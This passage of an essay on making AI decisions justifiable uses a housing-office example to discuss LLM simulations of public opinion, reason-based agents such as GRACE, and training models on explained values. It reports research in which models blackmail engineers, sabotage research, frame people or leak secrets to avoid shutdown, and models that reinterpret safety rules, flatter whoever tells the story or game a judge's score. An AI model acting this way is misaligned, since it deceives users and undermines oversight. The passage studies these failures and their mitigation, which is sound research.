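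The characters were also too alike. When GPT-6 Sol answered the original questionnaire, two characters of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for real people matched in the same way.

Jang and colleagues then put the characters into groups of six to debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the characters changed sides, and they responded to one another more as the debate went on. But in five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each character spoke alone and saw only its own earlier remarks, so persuasion doesn't seem to explain where those groups ended up.

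A comparison with a real event was just as discouraging. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before the main three-day session and 59.2% after it. Jang and colleagues built 498 characters from real survey respondents and had them debate the same question. With all six models, the debate ended with a majority against finishing the reactors.

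These results rule out using today's models in place of an opinion poll. But Scanlon's test depends on the strongest objection to each principle, however few people hold it, so it doesn't require a poll. Jang and colleagues think models may be more useful for bringing out arguments than for simulating a public, though their surveys couldn't test this because they recorded opinions. The characters' similarity to one another is a bad sign for this use too, because the decisive objection may come from someone unusual.

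*DOCKET* (2026) compares the points that models make about proposed US regulations with those in real public comments, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from one kind of commenter. A score of 1 means that a group gets the share of matches it would get by chance. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, scored between 0.85 for experts and 1.15 for government bodies, and the margin of error for every group included 1. Labour groups scored 0.94, but with a margin from 0.63 to 1.25, so the model could be under-representing them considerably. An earlier version of the measure had made labour look over-represented by two to four times, mainly because labour comments are concentrated in small consultations, where any point is more likely to be matched. Even a perfect score would cover only people who send in comments, which a family in a hostel is unlikely to do.

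### People who are not there to object

Habermas's demand can't be fully met. Some families who will need a flat next winter don't know it yet, and small children can't argue about housing rules. The complaint formula is especially sensitive to leaving people out. If the office forgets to include Mira, the largest burden under rule P falls from 9 to 1, while under Q it stays at 5. P then wins because the office has overlooked the person P hurts most.

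One reply is that someone else can speak for absent people, as trustees do for children. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a language model to do this. Based on the discussion at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, their tool simulated comments from relevant groups who weren't in the room. Participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions and raised valuable perspectives. The trial was small and didn't establish that the missing groups would have said the same things, but simulated comments can be useful prompts even when they're inaccurate.

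*Algorithms in the room* criticises the hope that such tools will lead powerful decision-makers to consider underrepresented groups. One danger is that an office with a simulated Mira will feel less need to hear from the real one. It would be safer for the office to use simulated objections when drafting a rule, and to let real applicants reopen the rule when they raise objections nobody imagined. The office would then consider absent people without treating a model's guess as their consent, but reopening the rule would come too late for the first family it hurts.

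### Who decides what is reasonable?

Suppose another applicant objects to rule Q because she dislikes people from Mira's district and hates waiting for one of them. Her distress might be intense enough to score 9. Most people would say her objection is unreasonable and shouldn't count. But if their reason is that it is wrong to hold someone's district against her, they are relying on the kind of moral judgment the test was supposed to produce.

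The same problem affects the choice of whose complaints to consider. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) discusses the owner of a for-profit prison whose business a new technology would badly damage. He is affected, but many people would not want his lost profits to shape the design. The paper tries out a definition that counts only legitimate stakeholders, meaning people who are owed a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the owner's complaints, except those about the basic rights that everyone has. But a developer must already know who is owed what in order to apply the definition.

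Scanlon's defenders can reply that the test was meant to restrict the kinds of argument people can use, not to derive morality from non-moral premises. The council has to name the individuals whom each rule burdens, compare their objections one by one, and apply the same standard to its own preferred rule. It can't override Mira's complaint by adding up many small inconveniences. People who disagree about morality can still agree to argue this way.

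This is a good defence of Scanlon's test as a discipline for people, but it makes the formula less attractive as a training target. Whoever assigns the scores decides what is reasonable, and a system trained on them will learn that person's judgments, mistakes included. If the developer scores Mira's burden under P as 4 instead of 9, the formula picks P, and the calculation won't reveal the error. Gabriel and Keeling could answer that the scores, too, should come from a fair process. That would give the scores more authority, though people could still challenge them.

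### Principles still need interpreting

Everyone in the city could agree on the principle "give the flat to the family in greatest need whose application is complete" and still disagree about whether Mira's application is complete if she uploaded every page and the office's software dropped one. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle questions like this. Somebody has to decide which facts matter and which principle comes first when two conflict.

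Razeghi draws on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons that developers use in training into three kinds. In the first, all the relevant principles favour the same answer. In the second, the principles conflict, and in the third, none of them clearly favours either answer. A large share of the data falls into the last two kinds, so the people or models labelling it have to use their own discretion. They sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour the same answer. The labellers' unrecorded choices can therefore determine how the system behaves, even when the developer has published an admirable list of principles.

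Levine and colleagues offer a partial reply by interpreting a rule according to the agreement it stands for. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. The ban has lost its purpose for that night, and a system that understood this could allow an exception. The housing agent could likewise interpret the completeness rule by its purpose. If the office needs the page to check the eviction date, and the landlord can confirm the date, the agent has no good reason to refuse. But a system allowed to interpret every rule this way is harder to predict, and it may also find a purpose that lets it search Chloe's archive.

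Razeghi doesn't expect to eliminate discretion, and compares it to that of judges, which is acceptable as long as they give reasons that others can review. Developers would have to record why one principle overrode another and test what a system does when it writes its own responses. If the office only asks the agent to choose between two ready-made letters to Mira, it won't find out how often the agent would have asked her for the missing page before refusing her.

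## Can reasons be built into the way a system decides?

Developers could record why one principle overrode another and then make the system decide by that record. Suppose the housing agent had a written list of reasons, ranked for when they conflict, and could act only as the list allowed. A letter giving the reason that settled the case would explain the refusal, and would also justify it if the list was good.

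Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence have designed agents of this kind. The usual way to teach an agent morals by reinforcement learning is to add a reward for good conduct. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object that with this method developers must put a number on the moral quality of every action, and that no one can state a justification for what the agent does. They keep rewards for the agent's ordinary task and use explicit reasons for the moral part.

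### Reasons, rules and a ranking

Baum and colleagues call their set of reasons a reason theory, and adapt it from the work of the philosopher John Horty. It has three parts:

- Reasons are facts about the situation, such as the fact that someone is drowning.
- Default rules link each reason to a type of action, such as a rescue. A default rule applies unless something overrides it.
- A priority order settles which rule gives way when the agent can't follow both. It may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

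In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simple world made of squares. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The agent has two rules and a ranking:

person on the bridge → wait

person drowning → rescue

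wait < rescue

If only one of these reasons is present, the agent follows the matching rule. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is blocking the way to them. The agent can begin a rescue only by stepping down the map onto the bridge, and waiting means not taking that step. The program therefore adds to the facts that the agent cannot both wait and rescue.

It then looks for a stable set of rules to accept. For each possible set, it works out which rules would be binding if it accepted that set. A rule is binding if its reason is present, the accepted rules don't contradict it, and no higher-ranked rule whose reason is present contradicts it. A set is stable if the binding rules are exactly the ones in the set.

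| Rules the program tries accepting | Rules that turn out binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue | No |
| Wait | None | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Wait and rescue | None | No |

Rescue wins, so the program removes every action that doesn't fit the accepted rule, using a filter that engineers call a shield. Only the step onto the bridge is left. If waiting had won, the shield would have removed that step and left the other five actions: moving left, right or up, pulling someone out, and doing nothing. The agent could then have chosen whichever best served its delivery.

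Without the ranking, "wait" and "rescue" would each be stable alone, and the agent would pick one at random.

### Correcting the agent case by case

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from an adviser, whom Baum and colleagues call a moral judge. When the agent does something wrong, the adviser tells it what type of action would have been right and why. Suppose the agent has both rules but no ranking, and waits while someone drowns. The adviser tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The program adds that rule if it is missing, and ranks it above every rule the agent followed on that occasion.

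A correction is more useful when it includes the reason. "You should have crossed the bridge" could mean that someone was drowning or that the package was late. If the agent is told that someone was drowning, it can apply the correction wherever someone is drowning. In the housing office, an official could tell the agent that it should have held the flat because Mira's children had nowhere to sleep. Mira would probably phrase her own objection the same way.

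But advisers may disagree. If another adviser later said that the agent should have waited, the program would rank each rule above the other. Each rule would then defeat the other under the three tests, and the only stable set would be the empty one. The agent would therefore be free to ignore both people. Baum and colleagues left inconsistent advice to future work and planned to begin with an automated adviser that never contradicts itself.

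### What the agent learned in a small world

Dargasz (2025) built such an agent for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and tested it mostly on maps of seven squares by seven. A hand-written program acted as the adviser. The agent had one network for deliveries, one for rescues, and one that predicted which steps would push someone off a bridge. It got information about whether anyone was on a bridge or in the water directly from the simulation. After 100 rounds with feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the adviser's ranking, which put rescue first.

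In 1,000 test runs, the system always delivered the package, and it completed a rescue in all 631 runs where someone ended up in the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of runs where its two duties conflicted, and it broke the lower-ranked rule only when the higher-ranked one required it.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. That agent also delivered every package and completed all 874 rescues, but it never pushed anyone. In this world, a drowning person stayed afloat long enough for the agent to let the other person cross first, and the agent had learned from its rewards to do so. It had even learned where people would fall in, and went there to wait for them.

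Dargasz considers this overfitting, meaning the agent learned habits that suit its training world and may fail elsewhere. She assumes the adviser didn't know how long anyone could stay afloat, and argues that putting rescue first is sound given that ignorance.

This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but anyone the agent pushed could object that a short wait would have saved everybody. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The 44 pushes were internally justified, but probably not externally.

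Dargasz also tested the agent in a less predictable world, starting every run at the moment of conflict. A collision now pushed someone into the water half the time, and a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. The agent completed the rescue in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed people 456 times. When she raised the chance of dying to 30%, rescues fell to 413 but the agent still pushed people 450 times, because none of its rules considered the odds. She acknowledges this limitation, since an adviser might reasonably want the likely consequences to affect the ranking.

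### GRACE

In January 2026 the same research group published a more general design that can surround almost any agent, including one built on a language model. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide each decision among three modules:

1. The Moral Module applies a reason theory to what the system has observed and lists the permitted types of action.
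2. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes whichever permitted action best serves the task.
3. The Guard checks the proposal against the list and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

A human or institutional adviser outside the system corrects the reason theory, as before.

In one example, an imaginary therapy assistant has two rules, to protect private information and to follow patients' explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy rule applies and the assistant does nothing. The adviser says it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the program adds a reporting rule that outranks the privacy rule. If the assistant later tries to phone for help, the Guard can check that it is calling an emergency number.

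Then the patient sends the same message but adds a plea not to intervene. The rule to follow his wishes now conflicts with the rule to report the danger, and nobody has ranked the two. The Moral Module therefore permits both actions, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. This is a serious weakness, because it leaves the hardest moral question to the module whose reasons are hardest to discover. A developer could instead make the system call a human whenever two unranked rules conflict.

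GRACE guarantees that no forbidden action gets through, however badly the Decision-Making Module behaves, provided that the system has observed the facts correctly and the Guard correctly identifies which actions fit the permitted types. The rules themselves could still be bad. Jahn and colleagues offer no theorem, and say that what can be guaranteed depends heavily on the application. When the effects of an action are uncertain, the Guard's check may be "probabilistic at best". They mention early working versions for reinforcement learning and for language models, but were still developing the full system and had not yet evaluated it.

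### Does such an agent act for the right reasons?

If acting for a reason just means that the reason made the difference, these agents have an advantage. The rescue rule applies only when someone is drowning, so nobody has to guess afterwards whether the drowning person was the agent's real reason for abandoning its delivery.

However, the reasons determine only which actions the agent may take. Suppose the housing rules permit giving the flat to any of four families, including Mira's, and the Decision-Making Module chooses another family because of Mira's postcode. The agent has followed every rule, and its record of reasons is accurate but omits the reason Mira's family didn't get the flat. To prevent this, the rules would have to narrow the choice to one family or require a lottery.

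The networks that carry out the rules can also fail. In one of Dargasz's tests, the agent trained with a person standing permanently on the left-hand of two bridges, and Dargasz then moved the person to the right-hand bridge. The agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict between its duties, because the network that predicted pushes had learned to treat only the left-hand bridge as dangerous. Retraining that network stopped the pushes, but the agent kept heading for the blocked bridge and delivered only 586 packages. It recovered fully only when she retrained the delivery network too. The agent trained on rewards also did poorly after the change, with 195 pushes and 477 deliveries, and needed retraining from scratch. Keeping the parts separate therefore makes faults easier to repair, but an inspector who read only the rules would have missed this one.

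Dargasz's experiments didn't test whether an agent can recognise the relevant facts, because the simulation supplied them. In the housing office, a learned program would have to read the applicants' documents. If it often misread the eviction notices used by landlords in Mira's district, the agent would refuse people there for leaving out pages they had sent.

### Reasons that nobody listed

An agent like this can't consider a hard frost until somebody adds frost to its list. If it starts with an empty list, it may ignore something important before learning that it matters, which is harmless in a simulation but not in a housing office. Dargasz suggests starting with reasons that many ethical theories support and refining them through feedback.

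Reasons that add up are also hard to capture in a ranking. The missing page might outweigh the children alone and the frost alone, but not both together. In a fixed ranking of single reasons, the page would still take priority. GRACE allows combined reasons, so a developer could add a rule for "children and frost", but ten reasons can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. In one version of Horty's framework, reasons also determine the ranking, so it can change with the circumstances. Dargasz describes this version, but her agent uses a fixed ranking.

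### Who should advise the agent?

The agent cannot tell good advice from bad. If an official told it to refuse Mira because of her postcode, it would add that rule as readily as any other. Baum and colleagues accept that their agent's actions are justified only if it learns good reasons, so whether it acts for the right reasons depends on the adviser.

Dargasz agrees that not just anyone should have the authority to impose their moral convictions through the agent. She also worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the test of what is right. She suggests involving ethicists and drawing on research into voting and public deliberation. This doesn't settle who decides what is reasonable, but people can at least dispute specific points when the rules are short and written down. Mira's lawyer could point to the rule about missing pages and propose another that should take priority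 over it.

Under GRACE, the adviser could be a user, an overseer, an expert committee or a mixture, so the office could let applicants submit corrections. Jahn and colleagues also allow for agents that challenge their own reason theory, but they give the adviser the final say. Such an agent can therefore revise its decisions in response to Mira's objection if the adviser accepts it.

### From a bridge to a conversation

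The bridge world has two morally relevant facts and six possible actions. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which steps begin a rescue and which count as waiting, and they leave how it would learn this to future research. The number of rule sets to check doubles with each new rule, so thirty rules would give more than a billion sets, though a program could skip rules whose reasons are absent.

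Language is harder because a system can do the same thing with many different words. A therapy assistant could reveal where a patient is by mentioning the ducks he likes to feed, and a housing agent could discourage Mira from applying without refusing her. To catch such hints, a Guard would have to interpret them. The obvious tool is another language model, but its judgments would be as hard to explain as the ones it was checking.

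The method is better suited to decisions that depend on a few recorded facts and have a few possible outcomes. The office could use explicit rules to decide who gets the flat, and use a language model only to read the files and write the letters. Mira could then challenge the rule that decided her case, but she would also need to see which facts the model had taken from her file.

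## What happens when models are trained on reasons and arguments?

Developers can try to teach a language model reasons instead of relying on explicit rules, and they have pursued two training targets. One is good conduct accompanied by reasons, which the model learns from examples of an AI system acting well and explaining why. The other is good argument itself, where a judge compares pieces of reasoning and rewards the better one.

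To train the housing agent in reasoned conduct, a supplier would collect fairly handled files, along with the reasons for each decision. If the supplier wanted good arguments instead, it would have the agent write several letters to Mira and reward the best-argued one, which might defend a bad refusal. Neither method directly trains the agent to state the actual reasons for its decisions.

### Teaching Claude why

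In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models.

The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost no cases of a model using tools such as email. The researchers blame this gap for the misbehavior. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned from the internet and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

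In their main tests, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model a chance to achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. To teach it better behaviour by example, they generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take such an opportunity, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%.

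The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model declined the bait, as it had in the earlier transcripts, but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. The researchers deleted the extra instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

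The most effective data consisted of conversations, very unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the tests.

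| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Transcripts of an AI declining the bait, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

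The advice result is the most convincing, because a model trained on near copies of a test can learn to pass it without improving anywhere else. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The experimental model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment.

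### Did the reasons do the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in their data mattered more than the actions. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model shows to users. They turned off the model's private thinking when they made these datasets, so the finding is about the kind of text that would appear in Mira's letter.

The last row of the table complicates their conclusion. Claude first drafted the advice under instructions that encouraged it to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. A new copy of Claude then rewrote the draft to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so adding thoughtful-looking advice evidently isn't enough.

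But the rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both. The earlier comparison separates them a little better, since the AI declined the bait in both sets of transcripts. Even there, more than the reasoning changed, because in one transcript with the extra instructions the AI also planned to document the problem and to object through proper channels to how people were measuring its performance. A model could learn those behaviors without learning why they are good.

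A cleaner test would keep each piece of advice word for word and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones. The improvement would have come from better advice if misconduct stayed at 1%, and from the reasons if it rose to 19%. For now, the results support training on carefully written, reasoned answers, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the reasons.

Misconduct also fell faster when the developers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, but Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

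A model could also memorise the constitution without being guided by it. The researchers found some evidence against this, because models whose answers to open-ended questions about values were more in line with the constitution also blackmailed less. But a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. If a clerk described the council's policy perfectly but gave a different answer when Mira asked for his own view, she would be unsure whether the policy or his view would decide her case.

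### The same behaviour for different reasons

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) in *Model Spec Midtraining* provides some stronger evidence that reasons matter. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a fondness for American things.

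Two copies of a small language model were each trained on documents discussing a different one of the specs, then on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy that had learned about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the explanations must have made the difference.

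The housing office has a similar problem with its past decisions. A thousand refusals for missing pages might teach the agent that the office needs to check eviction dates, or that careless people deserve less help. Both lessons fit the refusals, but only the first would give the agent a reason to telephone Mira's landlord. Explanations could determine which lesson the agent learns. They would work just as well for a supplier with bad reasons, because training on explanations can teach a fondness for American products as easily as a concern for people with little money.

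Li and colleagues also tried the method on serious misconduct. In the test, a model handled a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. In their spec, they explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents about the spec and then on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much.

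They compared their method with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024 to teach models to reason about safety rules in their chain of thought before answering. A version of deliberative alignment's first training stage left misconduct at 48% and 14%. With far more training examples, it matched their method on Qwen3-32B. So explanations reduced the number of examples the model needed, but they may add little when a developer has plenty.

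Li and colleagues then tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. They wrote three specs based on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced misconduct, so the experiment gives only qualified support to the idea that models need to know the reasons for rules.

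Explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This matters to Mira because a completeness rule is easy to misuse. An agent that knew only the rule might cite it to get rid of a difficult applicant.

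### Rewarding the better argument

All these methods start with conduct that the developers consider good. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, instead rewarded argument quality alone, hoping that a model that argues well would also judge well. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, in a tournament that it judged itself:

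1. A larger model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic literary works. A logic program checked that someone could fulfil either of the two duties in each dilemma but not both. This left 156 dilemmas.
2. The small model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics.
3. The same model compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments. It saw each pair in both orders, which made 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
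4. The training program turned these results into rewards.

To do this, the program estimated a strength s for each answer, using a formula that allows for ties:

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j))

The number ν is greater than 1, and a larger ν makes ties more likely. If two answers were equally strong and ν were 1.5, each would win 40% of the time and the other 20% would be ties. The reward r_i for an answer was its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers in its group:

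r_i = s_i − λ × (length of answer i − average length) / (standard deviation of length)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The program then compared each reward with the average of the other seven:

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other seven answers)

Training made answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. It adjusted only how the model wrote its visible answers, and the calculation excluded its private thinking.

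These formulas don't depend on whether a verdict is right. The model was also assigned its ethical theory, so the training resembled rewarding a barrister for arguing whatever case she was given.

The judge wasn't obviously incompetent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When it gave the same preference in both orders, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where the raters' preference was strongest. They then gave the trained model three sets of moral questions that it had not seen in training:

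| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever told the story, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

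The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It still sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before, which is a form of sycophancy. If Mira and her landlord each asked such a model who was right, it might well tell each of them that they were, and in firmer language than before.

An auditor could easily miss this, because an agent that gives the same verdict regardless of the order of the options seems to have a considered view. Changing the order is a common check on models' moral judgments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got an even lower flip rate, 2.1%, from the untrained model by putting four carefully chosen examples in its prompt, but the examples raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29%. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict may take the easiest premise available, the one in the question.

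### How an argument sounds

Rewarding arguments also changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" much more and wrote shorter sentences. It used "because", the most ordinary word for giving a reason, less often, and also used "though" and "even if" less. Of the style features that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues linked to the reward, words like "must" and "should" had the strongest positive association with it.

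The model had learned a new style of delivering verdicts, which it used under all five ethical theories. When it argued as a follower of Kant, it used less of Kant's vocabulary than before.

The evidence is mixed on whether rhetoric swayed the judge. The judge also rated each answer's logic, rhetoric and "dialectic", which is roughly how well the answer contributes to settling a disagreement. Its overall preferences followed its dialectic ratings most closely and its rhetoric ratings least. But the judge had only the text to go on, so an answer that only sounds as though it has dealt with an objection can earn the same reward as one that has. Models can probably learn to sound that way more easily than they can learn to deal with objections. The same danger arises when two models argue in front of a judge.

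De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the training with invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and again with the training also adjusting the model's private thinking. Both versions kept most of the gain in consistency, but neither fixed the sycophancy. They trained only one small model, once in each version, and nobody graded its arguments by hand. The judge shared the model's weaknesses, so a separate judge might have rewarded something better.

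They warn that the method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict fixed in advance, and they did not release the trained models.

### Scoring the decision as well

A developer could reward the decision together with the argument, so that eloquence alone wouldn't be enough. An and Du (2026) did this in *MoralReason* with three ethical theories: utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each theory, using dilemmas with two possible actions and no agreed answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, had decided which action fitted each theory.

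A fitting action earned 3 points, an unfitting one lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2 points. An unfitting action could therefore earn at most 1 point, while a fitting one earned at least 3.

An and Du then tested the models on 50 new dilemmas and scored how far their choices favoured one theory over the other two. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score began at 0.586 and never improved. These figures are somewhat inflated, because An and Du reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training.

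The experiment shows that a model can carry a pattern of moral choices over to new cases. It provides much less evidence about reasoning, because the scores measured only the choices, and the reward for using words from a list depended only on whether they appeared. A response with seven of those words would get the full 2 points even if they formed no argument.

A model's answer can also fit a moral theory without being justifiable to the people it affects. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. For the utilitarian model, the labeled answer is to kill him. A model could learn utilitarianism thoroughly and explain it well, and the wounded man would still have a powerful objection.

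In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used a judge model to score reasoning because matching words is a crude way to assess it. Singh trained models on a repeated game in which two players do well by cooperating but can gain by betraying each other. Each model earned points from the game, plus a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its moral reasoning. The judge assessed whether the reasoning was good, whether it supported the chosen action and whether the model seemed to be gaming the score.

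Singh then pressured the models to abandon their ethical behaviour. The largest, Gemma-2-27B, was much more resistant after this training, though one form of pressure still had a considerable effect. In a further experiment, training with random scores instead of the judge's brought no clear benefit, so what the judge rewarded mattered.

However, the training lowered the large model's accuracy on a standard set of yes-or-no moral questions from 78% to 66.5%. Another copy, which Singh had rewarded for its actions instead of its reasoning, dropped to the same level, so the loss wasn't specific to rewarding reasons. A smaller model's accuracy rose slightly.

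Singh also describes an "articulacy-commitment gap", in which a model learns to talk ethically without acting ethically. The clearest example comes from a much smaller model. The judge gave almost all of that model's responses the same score, so the reward did not favour better behaviour. The gap seemed to narrow in larger models, but Singh tested only a few. Nobody had checked the judge's scores against human moral judgments, so the models may partly have learned to produce whatever the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores highly.

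### When expecting to justify oneself helps people

People don't always decide better when they have to give reasons. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. In a Government Executive interview (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the kind that does, people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, they respect the audience but don't know its views, and they feel no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done.

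Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that people who know their audience's views, and have no earlier commitments to defend, will simply choose an answer the audience will accept. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, people who didn't know the audience's views thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate its objections. People who had to account for a decision that had already gone badly tended to look for ways to rationalise it.

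*Do the Right Thing*, which describes a simulated meeting of advertising agency staff, found that accountability could also lead professionals to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate information. A later review by Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations and increased age stereotyping among the effects researchers have linked to accountability.

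The self-judged tournament lacked most of the helpful features. The model had to defend an assigned theory, and it was its own audience, which is about as familiar as an audience can be. It came to sound firmer without judging better, as a person might after learning to please a particular boss.

The comparison is loose, because training changes a model's habits over many rounds, whereas these experiments asked how people think on a particular occasion. The problem is worse for models because a person may never learn what an unknown audience thinks, but a model trained with the same judge thousands of times will gradually learn that judge's preferences. The office's supplier could make those preferences harder to learn by using many judges who disagree with one another, and by letting the agent reach its own decision instead of assigning one to defend. It could also include former applicants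 among the judges, who might object to things that nobody at the supplier would notice.

### What developers say about teaching reasons

Anthropic wants its models to learn reasons. In January 2026, a spokesperson said that models need to "understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" (Nolan, 2026). The company published its new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, at the same time. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules. They try to explain the rules they do include and hope that Claude will agree with the reasoning. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation so well that it could have written the rules itself.

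They worry that a model can learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations. The cheese experiment gives this worry some support, since it shows that training a narrow habit can affect a model's behavior more broadly.

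Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if someone convinces it that doing so would be right, and even if it is confident in its own reasoning. This is sensible while a model can become more decisive without judging any better. They explain the commitment to Claude but don't want it to depend on Claude continuing to find the explanation convincing.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including honesty and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and that the new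 version explains existing principles more clearly. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the document and is exploring ways to train them to internalise its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

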